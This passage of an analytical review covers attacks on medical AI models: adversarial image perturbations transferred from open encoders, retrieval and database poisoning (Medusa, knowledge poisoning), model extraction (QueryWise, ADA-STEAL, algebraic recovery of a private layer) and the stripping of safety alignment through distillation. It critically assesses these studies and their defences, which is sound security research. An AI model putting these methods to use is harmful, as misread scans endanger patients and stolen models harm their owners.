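| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Open, general | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Open, medical | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, general | about 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general | about 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
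| MedVLM-R1 | Open, medical | about 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

MedFocusLeak had the highest combined score on every target, but its lead over earlier attacks on the closed models is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text gives the best earlier scores as 0.27 on Gemini and 0.225 on GPT-5, but the paper's results table has the higher figures shown here. The detailed ultrasound results label the GPT-5 column "(predicted)" without explanation, so it is unclear whether the researchers measured those values.

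The score of 0.48 is an average of ratings by a GPT-4 judge, not the share of diagnoses that were wrong. Under its instructions, the judge gives 0.7 or above for a meaningful change to a diagnostic detail, 0.4 to 0.6 for a minor or ambiguous change, and 0.2 to 0.3 for an answer that is worded differently but keeps its clinical meaning. An average of 0.48 could therefore come from many ambiguous changes, or from a mixture of clear successes and complete failures.

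The lowest scores go to answers that describe the wrong type of scan or add unrelated findings. A doctor would probably notice such an answer, so it is of little use to an attacker who wants a believable error, but the model has still failed. FOA-Attack, an earlier method, scored only about 0.07 on GPT-5, compared with 0.63 on InternVL. It may have badly disrupted GPT-5's answers rather than left them unchanged.

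The study also lacks a control that would show how much a finding changes without an attack. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI scans of 90 patients, then reversed the order of the images. Depending on the type of scan, GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5.6% or 14.4% of patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 11.1% or 21.1%, and the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma for 23.9% or 48.9%. Swapping the order of the two diagnoses in the request changed MedGemma's answer for more than half the patients. Some of the changes that a study attributes to an attack may therefore be ordinary instability.

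In a smaller test, Ghosh and colleagues did count wrong answers. They asked models to classify 100 chest X-rays, and BioMedLlama-Vision got more than 90% wrong under attack. But they did not report the model's error rate on the unaltered X-rays, so the effect of the attack is uncertain.

### Smaller changes and human readers

The attack weakened when the researchers allowed smaller changes to the pixels.

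| Largest change, in brightness levels | Change in Qwen2.5-VL's findings | Change in Gemini 2.5 Pro's findings | Change in MedVLM-R1's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

With 4 or 8 levels, Gemini's scores are only slightly above the range for findings whose meaning has not changed. The main results therefore depend on a budget more than six times the 2.5 levels that Bortsova and colleagues chose as a subtle change, although MedFocusLeak does not alter the diagnostic region.

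Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 altered images of each type from 1 to 5. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.94 for how misleading the text was and 3.5 for image quality. On the quality scale, 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable, and 5 means the image looks the same as the original. The interns must therefore have noticed changes in many of the images, which does not support the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. MedFocusLeak still scored higher for image quality than two earlier attacks, which averaged 3.1 and 1.5. The test did not measure whether a radiologist would notice anything wrong during routine work, without being told to compare images.

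### Which open models the attack needed

All the surrogates that Ghosh and colleagues name are general-purpose encoders. The attack used MedSAM, a medical model, only to find the region to avoid, which an attacker with some knowledge of anatomy could outline by hand. Withholding open medical models would not have stopped this attack, so their release added little risk in this case. This account has a gap, because the attention term uses a part of a network that combines image and text, which CLIP encoders do not have, and the paper does not name the model that supplied it.

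The LAION encoder seems to have mattered most. When the researchers removed it, the change in Gemini's findings scored 0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.31 when they removed one of the others. The result is hard to interpret, because a score that low should mean that Gemini described the wrong kind of scan or added unrelated findings, not that it gave the right diagnosis.

Ghosh and colleagues did not include an open medical encoder among their surrogates, so their study does not show whether one would help an attacker. CLIP learned mainly from everyday pictures and captions, and may barely distinguish mild from moderate disease. An encoder trained on scans and reports might represent such differences better and so produce stronger attacks. To find out, researchers would have to add one to the surrogates and attack the same closed models again.

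### Medusa and systems that look up reports

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did use open medical encoders as surrogates, although its targets were not commercial models. It attacked systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, which look up relevant documents before answering. In these systems, an encoder computes the features of a new X-ray and compares them with those of stored reports. The system then gives the X-ray and the five closest reports to a vision-language model, which uses them to write its own report.

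Medusa alters the X-ray so that the system retrieves reports of a disease the patient does not have. Let s₀ be the cosine between the features of the X-ray and those of its true report, and s₁, …, s_K the cosines with K false reports that the attacker has chosen. The attack minimises

L = −log( A / (A + B) )

where A is the sum of e^(sₖ/τ) over the false reports and B is e^(s₀/τ). The constant τ, here 0.07, magnifies small differences. Suppose there is one false report, with a cosine of 0.20, and the true report has a cosine of 0.30. The false report's share, A / (A + B), is then 19%, and L is 1.64. If the attack exchanges the two cosines, the share rises to 81% and L falls to 0.21. A modest shift in the features can therefore change which reports the system retrieves.

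The surrogates were three open medical encoders (MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT) and a general CLIP encoder. Shang and colleagues penalised perturbations whose gradients differed between surrogates, to avoid overfitting to any one of them. They computed each perturbation on some surrogates, then refined it on the rest.

The test used 100 chest X-rays that the system had correctly read as normal. An attack counted as successful if a DeepSeek language model classified the new report as diagnosing the chosen disease. The model's labels matched those of human annotators on 96.6% of a sample of 500 reports. The table shows how often the attack produced a false diagnosis of pneumonia when LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, generated the reports.

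| Encoder used for retrieval | Design of its image encoder | Success at 2 levels | Success at 8 levels | Success at 32 levels | Best earlier attack at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 98% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| BiomedCLIP | Larger transformer (ViT-L/14) | 48% | 66% | 93% | 31% |
| MONET | Convolutional (ResNet-50) | 14% | 63% | 87% | 2% |

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of over 90%, but in this table only the largest budget reaches that average. When LLaVA wrote the reports, or when the disease was oedema (fluid in the lungs), the average at 32 levels was 82% to 83%. A change of 32 levels is twice the largest change used in MedFocusLeak, and Shang and colleagues report no test of whether radiologists would notice it.

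The paper describes the surrogates and targets as having completely different architectures, but three of the four surrogates used ViT-B/16, the same image encoder design as PMC-CLIP. This probably helps explain why the smallest changes worked so well on PMC-CLIP and so poorly on the convolutional MONET. Bortsova and colleagues had earlier found the same advantage for surrogates that share the target's architecture.

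Medusa shows that open medical encoders can be enough to attack a medical system whose weights the attacker does not have. When the researchers removed the general CLIP encoder, the success rate at 8 levels fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points. They did not test the general encoder alone, so we don't know how much the medical encoders added. They also tested only attacks that cause false alarms in healthy patients, not attacks that hide a disease.

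A retrieval system can expose a closed model to a similar attack if the encoder that finds the documents is open. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) left the patient's scan unchanged and added 40 altered images with subtly false reports to the database. They tested the attack on models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. In one test with the older GPT-4o and a CLIP encoder, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays fell from about 90% to 78%. On a second collection, it fell by only about one percentage point. The attacker must be able to add entries to the database but doesn't need the weights of the model that writes the answer.

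### Tests on newer commercial models

OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers have attacked several of their successors with everyday photographs, again using CLIP encoders as surrogates. Zhang and colleagues made GPT-5.4 misdescribe 81.7% of the photographs they tested. They changed pixels by an average of at most 8 brightness levels, with larger changes to the objects a caption would mention.

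Nie and colleagues attempted the harder task of making the models describe a particular scene that was not in the photograph. They counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the model's description and a description of the chosen scene above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack used several late layers of each surrogate instead of only the last, and randomly switched off parts of the networks while calculating the perturbation. Both measures make the perturbation less dependent on the details of one encoder.

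| Target | Success at 8 levels | Success at 12 levels | Success at 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |

M-Attack, an earlier method, used the same three surrogates but succeeded on only 29.1% of images against GPT-5.4 at 16 levels. The improvement therefore came entirely from using already public encoders better. One of the three was the LAION encoder that MedFocusLeak relied on heavily. Computing an altered image took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card and required no queries to the target.

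Nie and colleagues also found that the attack reduced the average accuracy of six commercial models on questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%, a drop far too large to be explained by ordinary instability in the models' answers.

More reasoning did not protect the models. The attack success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Ghosh and colleagues had suggested that reasoning models resist attack better, based on the low scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1. But GPT-5 had the same combined score as Gemini in their study, and the models differed in many other ways.

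These results make it likely that newer commercial models would also misread some altered scans, but they do not show how often. Replacing one everyday scene with another changes an image's meaning much more than turning mild disease into moderate disease, and CLIP's training is better suited to the first kind of change. Medical tests of the newer models have mostly examined other weaknesses. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-5.2 lost accuracy on medical questions when the researchers added misleading captions, a method that needs no gradients or surrogate model.

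## Experiments in copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker uses a closed model's answers to build a copy of it. Open models matter because the attacker needs starting weights for the copy and suitable training material.

### How extraction works

The attacker first collects unlabelled images x₁, …, x_N of the kind the target reads. They send each one to the target F and record its answer, yᵢ = F(xᵢ). They then train a network G, with weights φ, to make this sum as small as possible:

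L(G_φ(x₁), y₁) + … + L(G_φ(x_N), y_N)

The loss L grows as the copy's answer moves away from the target's. This is ordinary training, except that the labels come from the target instead of from doctors. Some targets return a probability for every class, which gives the attacker more information than the top answer alone. An image with a 55% probability of cancer and one with 99% both get the answer "malignant", but only the first is close to the boundary with another class.

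Finally, the experimenters test the copy on new images with known diagnoses to measure its accuracy and its agreement with the target. Agreement alone doesn't determine accuracy. If the target is right on 90 of 100 images and the copy agrees with it on 80, the copy could be right on anywhere from 70 images, if it repeats all ten of the target's errors, to 90, if it diagnoses those ten images correctly.

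*Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) distinguishes accuracy extraction from fidelity extraction. Accuracy extraction aims for a copy that gives correct answers, preferably without the target's errors, which suits a competitor who wants to sell it. An attacker who wants a surrogate for transfer attacks needs fidelity extraction, because the copy has to behave like the target, including its errors.

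### QueryWise and the gallbladder classifier

In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2024) tried to copy a classifier that sorts ultrasound images of the gallbladder into normal, benign and malignant. Their simulated attacker could send 5,000 images and saw only the top answer for each. The images were frames from 64 public ultrasound videos, which contain 15,800 frames.

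Most earlier methods train the copy only on the images that the attacker has sent to the target, which here would leave about 10,800 frames unused. The researchers' method, QueryWise, also uses these frames. It first trains an ordinary copy, called the anchor model, on the 5,000 images and the target's answers. The anchor then stays fixed while a second network, the student, trains on all the frames to become the final copy. On the 5,000 queried images, the student learns from the target's answers and the anchor's probabilities. On the rest, it learns from estimates by the anchor and a third network, the teacher, but only where the anchor is at least 95% confident.

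The teacher starts with the anchor's weights and slowly follows the student. After each training step, the attacker replaces every teacher weight θₜ with 0.999θₜ + 0.001θₛ, where θₛ is the student's corresponding weight. If a teacher weight is 0.50 and the student's jumps to 0.60, the teacher's moves only to 0.5001. The teacher therefore smooths out sudden changes in the student, while the anchor keeps the student close to the target's answers.

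The target model's accuracy was 90.16%. Raj and colleagues trained eleven copies, six of which appear here. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and DeiT is a transformer.

| Copy's network | Choice of queries | Training | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Random | Ordinary | 66.39% | 71.31% |
| ResNet50 | Random | QueryWise | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| ResNet50 | Varied images | Ordinary | 71.31% | 68.85% |
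| ResNet50 | Varied images | QueryWise | 72.95% | 80.33% |
| DeiT | Random | Ordinary | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| DeiT | Random | QueryWise | 77.05% | 77.05% |

QueryWise improved every copy, but only by one to seven of the 122 test images. A competitor would choose the DeiT copy for its accuracy, while an attacker looking for a surrogate might prefer the ResNet50 copy for its 80.33% agreement with the original model. The researchers did not test attacks using any of the copies.

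The title refers to proprietary models, but the target was RadFormer, which its developers had already published. The researchers hid its weights from the simulated attacker. Chetan Arora co-wrote both this study and the papers that introduced RadFormer and the video collection. The videos may therefore resemble RadFormer's training images more closely than any data an outsider could find for copying a company's product.

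Extraction worked less well on a second target model, which detects COVID-19 in lung ultrasound with an accuracy of 89.91%. An ordinary copy reached 65.97% and a QueryWise copy 63.87%. The QueryWise copy recognised 33.12% of COVID-19 cases, compared with 83.43% for the target.

Unsuitable images make copying harder still. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an attempt to copy a classifier of colon tissue by sending it everyday photographs and pictures of kidney cells. The copy was only 37% to 40% accurate, though random guessing among the nine tissue types would be right about 11% of the time.

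One of the study's peer reviewers objected that 5,000 queries is not a "limited" number in medicine. It is about four times the 1,255 images in the dataset used for RadFormer. Raj and colleagues replied that some attacks on ordinary image classifiers need millions of queries, and that their attacker needs only unlabelled images. Not needing labels spares the attacker real work, since biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses in RadFormer's data. But for a rare disease, an outsider may not find even 5,000 unlabelled images.

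### The comparison with radiologists

Raj and colleagues present their best copy's win over two radiologists, who scored 70.0% and 68.3%, as a significant achievement. The radiologists' scores come from Basu (2022), who describes a test set of 122 images (31 normal, 49 benign and 42 malignant). The copy's score of 77.05% fits the same test set, since it equals 94 correct answers out of 122.

If a model is right on a share p of n independent images, the 95% interval around that share extends this far in each direction:

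1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The copy's accuracy of 77.05% on 122 images has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 69.6% to 84.5%. The better radiologist's score is just inside that range and is about as uncertain. The real uncertainty is greater, because RadFormer's collection averages nearly six images per patient and images of the same patient tend to be alike. The researchers also picked the best of eleven copies using the same images on which they report its accuracy, which favours the copy.

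These accuracy figures count any confusion among the three classes as an error, including a benign image classified as normal. The copy loses its lead when the task is only to decide whether an image shows cancer. It found 90% of the cancers and correctly cleared 76% of the other images, for an overall accuracy of about 81%. The better radiologist found 70.7% and cleared 87.3%, or about 82% overall. The copy missed about four cancers and raised about 19 false alarms, while the radiologist's rates correspond to about 12 missed cancers and 10 false alarms.

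The radiologists also had to judge each image without any of the patient information they normally have. The experiment is evidence that 5,000 answers can produce a moderately accurate copy, but not that the copy is better than a radiologist.

### Defences against extraction

Raj and colleagues tested three defences that alter the target model's answers to mislead a copy trained on them. Maximum Angular Deviation (MAD) and Gradient Redirection (GRAD²) are meant to push the copy's training in a wrong direction. Adaptive Misinformation (AM) gives misleading answers to queries that look unlike the target's usual images. The defences needed gradients that the full RadFormer could not provide, so the researchers used a simplified version. The table shows accuracy.

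| Model | No defence | MAD | AM | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
| Copy, random queries | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Copy, queries on uncertain images | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Copy, varied queries | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

Apart from small differences that could be chance, no defence reduced the accuracy of all three copies, and each copy did better under at least one defence or was barely affected by it. MAD also lowered the target's accuracy by nine percentage points, which a clinic could hardly accept. AM looks more promising than the researchers' summary suggests, because it lowered the accuracy of two copies by 13 and 9 points while the target misread only one more image. A reviewer complained that the paper overstated the failure of the defences, and Raj and colleagues answered that none worked consistently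 against every attack. The table supports that narrower claim, but 122 images are too few to show which defence is best. Raj and colleagues did not test the defences against QueryWise itself.

A provider can also look for suspicious queries. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) found that this can expose an attacker who sends unrelated photographs, but that an attacker with enough unlabelled images similar to the target's training data was "virtually undetectable". If an attacker sends gallbladder scans to a gallbladder classifier, the queries look much like a clinic's, apart from their number.

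### ADA-STEAL and chest X-ray reports

In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to copy a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Report writing is much harder to copy than a choice among three classes, because the copy has to learn which findings to mention and how to describe them. Their attacker had no X-rays and began with 500 images from CIFAR-100, a public collection of small everyday photographs.

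The target writes a radiology report even about a photograph of a mushroom, but these reports are short and repetitive and rarely mention disease. The researchers' method, ADA-STEAL, tries to draw out more varied reports in three steps:

1. The attacker sends the pictures to the target and trains a copy on its reports.
2. Zephyr-7B, an open language model, writes varied descriptions of chest X-rays, most of them with abnormalities. It sees no images.
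3. The attacker uses FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, on the copy to alter each picture so that the copy's report moves towards one of these descriptions. They then send the altered picture to the target and add its new report to the training data.

The attacker repeats this until they have sent 1,500 queries. The third step is a transfer attack, but an unusual one because the attacker wants a more informative answer and does not care whether a person would notice the change. After the alteration, the target's report on the mushroom picture listed an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The paper prints the FGSM formula with a plus sign, which would move the copy's output away from the chosen description. This may be a misprint, or the benefit may come from varying the pictures in general. Without Zephyr's descriptions, ADA-STEAL still beat ordinary copying, but by less.

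Shen and colleagues tried to copy CheXagent, another published model, from two starting points. One was IDEFICS, an open general model for images and text. The other was CheXagent itself, with its medically trained language part replaced by the original Mistral-7B weights. The table gives RadGraph scores, which measure how well the findings in a report match those of a radiologist, with higher scores being better.

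| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Target (CheXagent) | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before copying | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS, ordinary copying | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS, ADA-STEAL | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| Modified CheXagent before copying | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Modified CheXagent, ordinary copying | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| Modified CheXagent, ADA-STEAL | 18.7 | 25.8 |

The IDEFICS copy achieved about three quarters of the target's score on both collections of X-rays. It came closer on measures of wording, at 88% to 93%, so it learned to imitate the target's wording better than its findings. The modified CheXagent reached 90% and 99% of the target's RadGraph score, but this attacker already had most of the target's medical image-reading parts, which contradicts the paper's premise that the attacker knows nothing about the target's design.

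All these scores compare the models' reports with radiologists' reports, so they measure accuracy, not how often the copy and the target describe the same finding in the same patient. The target's own scores were also modest, so matching them is a limited achievement. When the target was Med-Flamingo, a weaker medical model, the copy scored 1.2 and the target scored 2.7.

ADA-STEAL did worse when it started from real X-rays than from photographs, with RadGraph scores of 7.9 and 14.1 respectively on MIMIC-CXR. Shen and colleagues explain that the alterations distort real scans. An attacker who had X-rays could send them unaltered, and might do better than either. The researchers tested no defences. They note that existing ones mostly add noise to probabilities, which does not suit written reports, and that a medical report has to remain truthful.

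### Open models as starting weights

Both studies began with published weights, as most extraction experiments do. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the copy also benefits from having the same starting weights as the target. The target was a version of BERT, an open language model, fine-tuned for a particular task. The attacker fine-tuned another copy of BERT on the target's answers to sentences from Wikipedia or even to random strings of words.

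In judging whether a film review is positive, the target was 93.1% accurate. The copy was 91.4% accurate and agreed with the target 94.9% of the time. The researchers estimated the cost at $62. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the copy reached 77.8% against the target's 85.8%. Hiding the target's probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy only to 77.1%.

BERT comes in two sizes, and Krishna and colleagues tested copies that matched the target's size and copies that didn't. On the harder task, a copy built on the large version reached 77.8% when the target was also large and 76.3% when it was small. A copy built on the small version reached 75.7% when the target was also small and 72.5% when it was large. Matching the target's size helped, but less than starting from a stronger model. XLNet, a more capable open model, made a better copy of a question-answering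 BERT than BERT itself did.

Copying worked much worse without a pretrained language model as the starting point. Krishna and colleagues trained a smaller network, QANet, to answer questions about a text. It scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 with questions made from Wikipedia text. When the copy started from BERT, using the Wikipedia questions lowered the score by only 4.5 points.

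Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, found an even larger difference with photographs. After 10,000 queries, a copy that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy, close to the target's 78.4%, while a copy of the same design that started from random weights reached 20.1%. They argue that shared starting weights give the attacker knowledge about the target. But a network with random weights would struggle to learn 256 categories from 10,000 photographs even with perfect labels, so much of the gap may come from having good starting weights, whether or not the target shares them.

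*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared two pretrained starting points. Its targets were public image models adapted with LoRA, which adds small trained parts to a model. The attacker created training images with an image generator and sent the target up to 10,000 queries.

| Images | Target's accuracy | Copy from the same public model | Copy from a different public model |
|---|---|---|---|
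| Birds | 88.09% | 73.23% | 50.14% |
| General objects | 94.47% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Food | 91.07% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| Flowers | 98.66% | 87.46% | 61.16% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 96.60%, "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning when the copy and the target are built on different public models. But that figure is the ratio of the copy's accuracy to the target's on indoor scenes when both used the same public model. The best ratio with different models was 76.09%. The comparison is also flawed because the second public model was trained on a smaller image collection by another method and may be worse for this purpose. To separate the effect of a mismatch from that of a weaker starting model, the researchers would have to swap the two models, as Krishna and colleagues did with BERT.

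The closest evidence for medical models is that the modified CheXagent made a better copy than IDEFICS by the clinical measure. The two differed in design as well as in medical training, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Raj and colleagues did not compare medical starting weights with general ones. RadFormer and its copies all started from ImageNet weights, but the best copy was still 13 points behind RadFormer.

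In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune LLaMA-3 8B, an open general model, at a cost of about $12. They report that the resulting copy performed well on ordinary medical questions but gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful requests, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for LLaMA-3 before fine-tuning. The training data contained no examples of Meditron refusing a request, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened LLaMA-3's existing safeguards. Meditron is a poor example of the carefully protected products the study is about, because it is free to download and gave unsafe answers to two thirds of harmful requests.

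### When the target uses a frozen public encoder

If a product uses a frozen public encoder, the attacker only has to copy its private final layer. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* describes an attack that uses algebra to recover this layer from BERT-based systems.

A simple case shows why this can be so efficient. Suppose an encoder gives two features, v₁ and v₂, and the private layer computes w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + b. The attacker runs three images through the public encoder and obtains the features (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The product gives these images scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 2.0. This makes three equations with three unknowns:

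0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ + b = 1.0

0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ + b = 0.4

w₁ + b = 2.0

The only solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0, so the attacker has an exact copy of the private layer. If the product returns a probability p instead of a score, the attacker can recover the score as log(p / (1 − p)).

UNI2-h produces 1,536 features, so an attacker could in principle recover a two-class linear layer built on it from the probabilities returned for 1,537 sufficiently different tissue images. Rounded probabilities would make the solution less exact, and if the product returned only its top answer, the attacker would have to train an approximate layer instead. Products that combine thousands of tiles from a slide are also more complicated than one linear layer. Still, the attacker would have to learn far less than someone copying the whole network.

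### Open models as a source of labels and queries

An attacker can also use an open model to label some images without querying the target. StolenLoRA does this with an image generator. If the attacker prompts the generator for a picture of a particular flower, the flower's name serves as a provisional label, or pseudo-label. The method accepts this label when the copy predicts it with high confidence, and uses its queries on the remaining pictures. When the copy and target used different public models, this raised accuracy on all five image collections, for example from 51.75% to 65.01% on general objects. When they used the same model, accuracy rose on three collections and fell on two.

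In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) used an existing text classifier to select queries relevant to the target's task from a public collection of sentences, then removed near-duplicates. They report that their copies behaved more like the target after fewer queries. An attacker could similarly use an open medical model to select X-rays that probably show the disease a product looks for.

QueryWise gets its pseudo-labels from the anchor, which learned from the target. A published medical classifier could provide pseudo-labels before the first query, but Raj and colleagues did not try this. The benefit would depend on the task. A classifier that labels images almost as well as the target would save many queries, but an attacker who had one would have little reason to copy the target.

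### A free alternative

A competitor gains from copying a closed product only if the copy is better than the models anyone can download. The IDEFICS copy of CheXagent, made with 1,500 queries, reached only three quarters of the clinical score of CheXagent itself, which is free to download.

Open models therefore make extraction both easier and less rewarding. Which effect is larger depends on how far ahead the closed product is. If a hospital can get similar results from MedGemma, whose terms allow commercial products, a stolen copy of the closed model is worth little. If a company has rare patient data that gives its product a large lead, an open model is more useful as a starting point for copying the product than as a substitute for it. None of these experiments measured what attackers would choose to do. A free alternative also does not deter an attacker who needs a surrogate for one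 particular product.

### Licence breaches and proof of origin

Stealing an open model means breaking its licence, and a publisher who suspects this has to show that a product comes from its model. An unchanged copy of the weights is easy to recognise because it matches the original exactly. If the model has been fine-tuned or distilled, the publisher needs other evidence, and it often cannot inspect the product's weights.

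A watermark is a distinctive behaviour that an owner adds to a model so that copies will inherit it. Krishna and colleagues tested one in which the target gives wrong answers to 0.1% of queries and records them. On the sentence task, that was about 393 of 392,702 queries. A copy trained without the watermark gave the recorded wrong answers 2.8% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a copy trained on the watermarked answers. With longer training, the watermarked copy's rate rose to 87.2%.

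Deliberately giving wrong answers would be hard to justify in medicine, since a service that reads 100,000 scans a year would misreport about 100 of them. The method also requires control over the answers. Google can't insert wrong answers when someone runs MedGemma on their own computer, so it couldn't use this method to trace a model distilled there. It would have to build the watermark into the weights before release, and users could then weaken it by further training.

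A watermark does not prevent copying even when it works, and the owner can check for it only in models that it can query. Krishna and colleagues note that an attacker can keep the copy private, retrain it on other queries or give random answers to the watermarked ones. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports a way of copying language models that needs fewer queries and weakens watermarks. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) finds critical limitations in current defences generally.

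A fingerprint requires no change to the model. The owner looks for inputs that produce an unusual answer from the model and its descendants but not from unrelated models. Adversarial examples are one possible source of such inputs. In the pathology experiments, however, the pattern computed on UNI2-h also disrupted six other encoders, so a fingerprint based on a similar effect could implicate a company that had never used UNI2-h. The owner would first have to test the fingerprint on many independently trained models.

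A fingerprint match can at most show that one model probably descends from another, not that anyone broke a licence. Two companies may lawfully build on MedGemma, and their products would share its fingerprint. A match with UNI2-h in a commercial product would be stronger evidence of a breach, but the publisher would still have to check whether the company had permission.

*PRADA* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, the misuse of open medical datasets. For a publisher of medical weights, the more relevant test would be whether a mark survives when a hospital or company fine-tunes the model on its own scans, and leaves every diagnosis unchanged.

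## What has been observed in products and hospitals

An attack computed on an open model can harm patients only if a clinical system contains that model or one like it. Hospitals and companies have announced several such systems. The best-documented ones process text or look up guidelines, and do not read scans in routine care.

### Clinical uses of MedGemma

Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. Google trained it to interpret health records and medical literature, according to *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026). The uses recorded so far involve earlier versions of MedGemma.

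Qmed Asia runs AskCPG, a service that answers clinicians' questions about Malaysia's official treatment guidelines. Google's *Elevating national guideline inquiries with MedGemma's multimodal reasoning* describes how the company made the service accept images. Qmed Asia had GPT-5 write captions for 1,676 chest, eye and skin images, then fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter MedGemma on them. When a clinician submits an image, MedGemma describes it in text, and AskCPG uses that description to find and apply the relevant guideline.

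Qmed Asia launched the version of its reference tool AskCPG with images in July 2025, and over a thousand health professionals now use the tool each month. In January 2026, Golden and Mahvar still called the image feature's installations "pilot deployments", and Qmed Asia describes running the system inside hospitals as a future step.

Qmed Asia adapted MedGemma using a form of LoRA, the method also used to adapt the medical SAM that Xia and colleagues attacked. Anyone who downloads MedGemma therefore probably has most of the part of AskCPG that reads images. But an attacker would have to alter an image before a clinician submits it, and the clinician can look at the same image and judge whether the answer fits.

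Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration used MedGemma to extract data from more than 30,000 pathology reports. Golden and Mahvar explain that the agency analysed the results statistically to inform its policy on lung cancer surgery. The work used text about past patients, so altered scans could not have affected it. The agency's tools for doctors and patients use other models. McDonough, in *How Google and Taiwan are building an AI blueprint for public health*, describes the agency's own diabetes risk model and an assistant that runs on Gemini, Google's closed model.

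Other uses are at an earlier stage. Google Research's *MedGemma* reports that developers at DeepHealth "have been exploring" MedSigLIP, the separately published image encoder, for sorting chest X-rays by urgency and finding nodules. According to Google's *Announcing the winners of the MedGemma Impact Challenge*, more than 850 teams entered a competition to build on Google's open health models, but one of the winning entries is a demonstration, and competition entries may never be used on patients.

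### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

DeepSeek, an open-weight, general-purpose language model from China, has spread much further. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports that more than 830 Chinese hospitals had installed it on their own systems by June 2025.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 installations of DeepSeek in 48 of them. The earliest dated from 10 February 2025, less than a month after the model's release, and 36 more followed within a month. The hospitals said they would use 35 of the installations to help with diagnosis, 29 to write clinical records, 28 to coordinate appointments and 23 to recommend treatments, with many installations having several uses.

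These figures come from the hospitals' own announcements, which do not show how often doctors consult the model or whether it has moved from a trial into routine care. Hospitals mentioned an assessment before use for 21 of the 58 installations, but none explained how they had carried it out. Jiang and colleagues also found 27 published studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, none of which tested a hospital's own installation.

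In 32 of the 58 cases, the hospital did not name the version it had installed. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Peking Union Medical College Hospital as using the full model with 671 billion parameters, and Chongqing University Three Gorges Hospital as using a smaller one with 70 billion. When a hospital does name its version, readers know which weights to download, but not how the hospital has adapted them or which documents it has connected to them.

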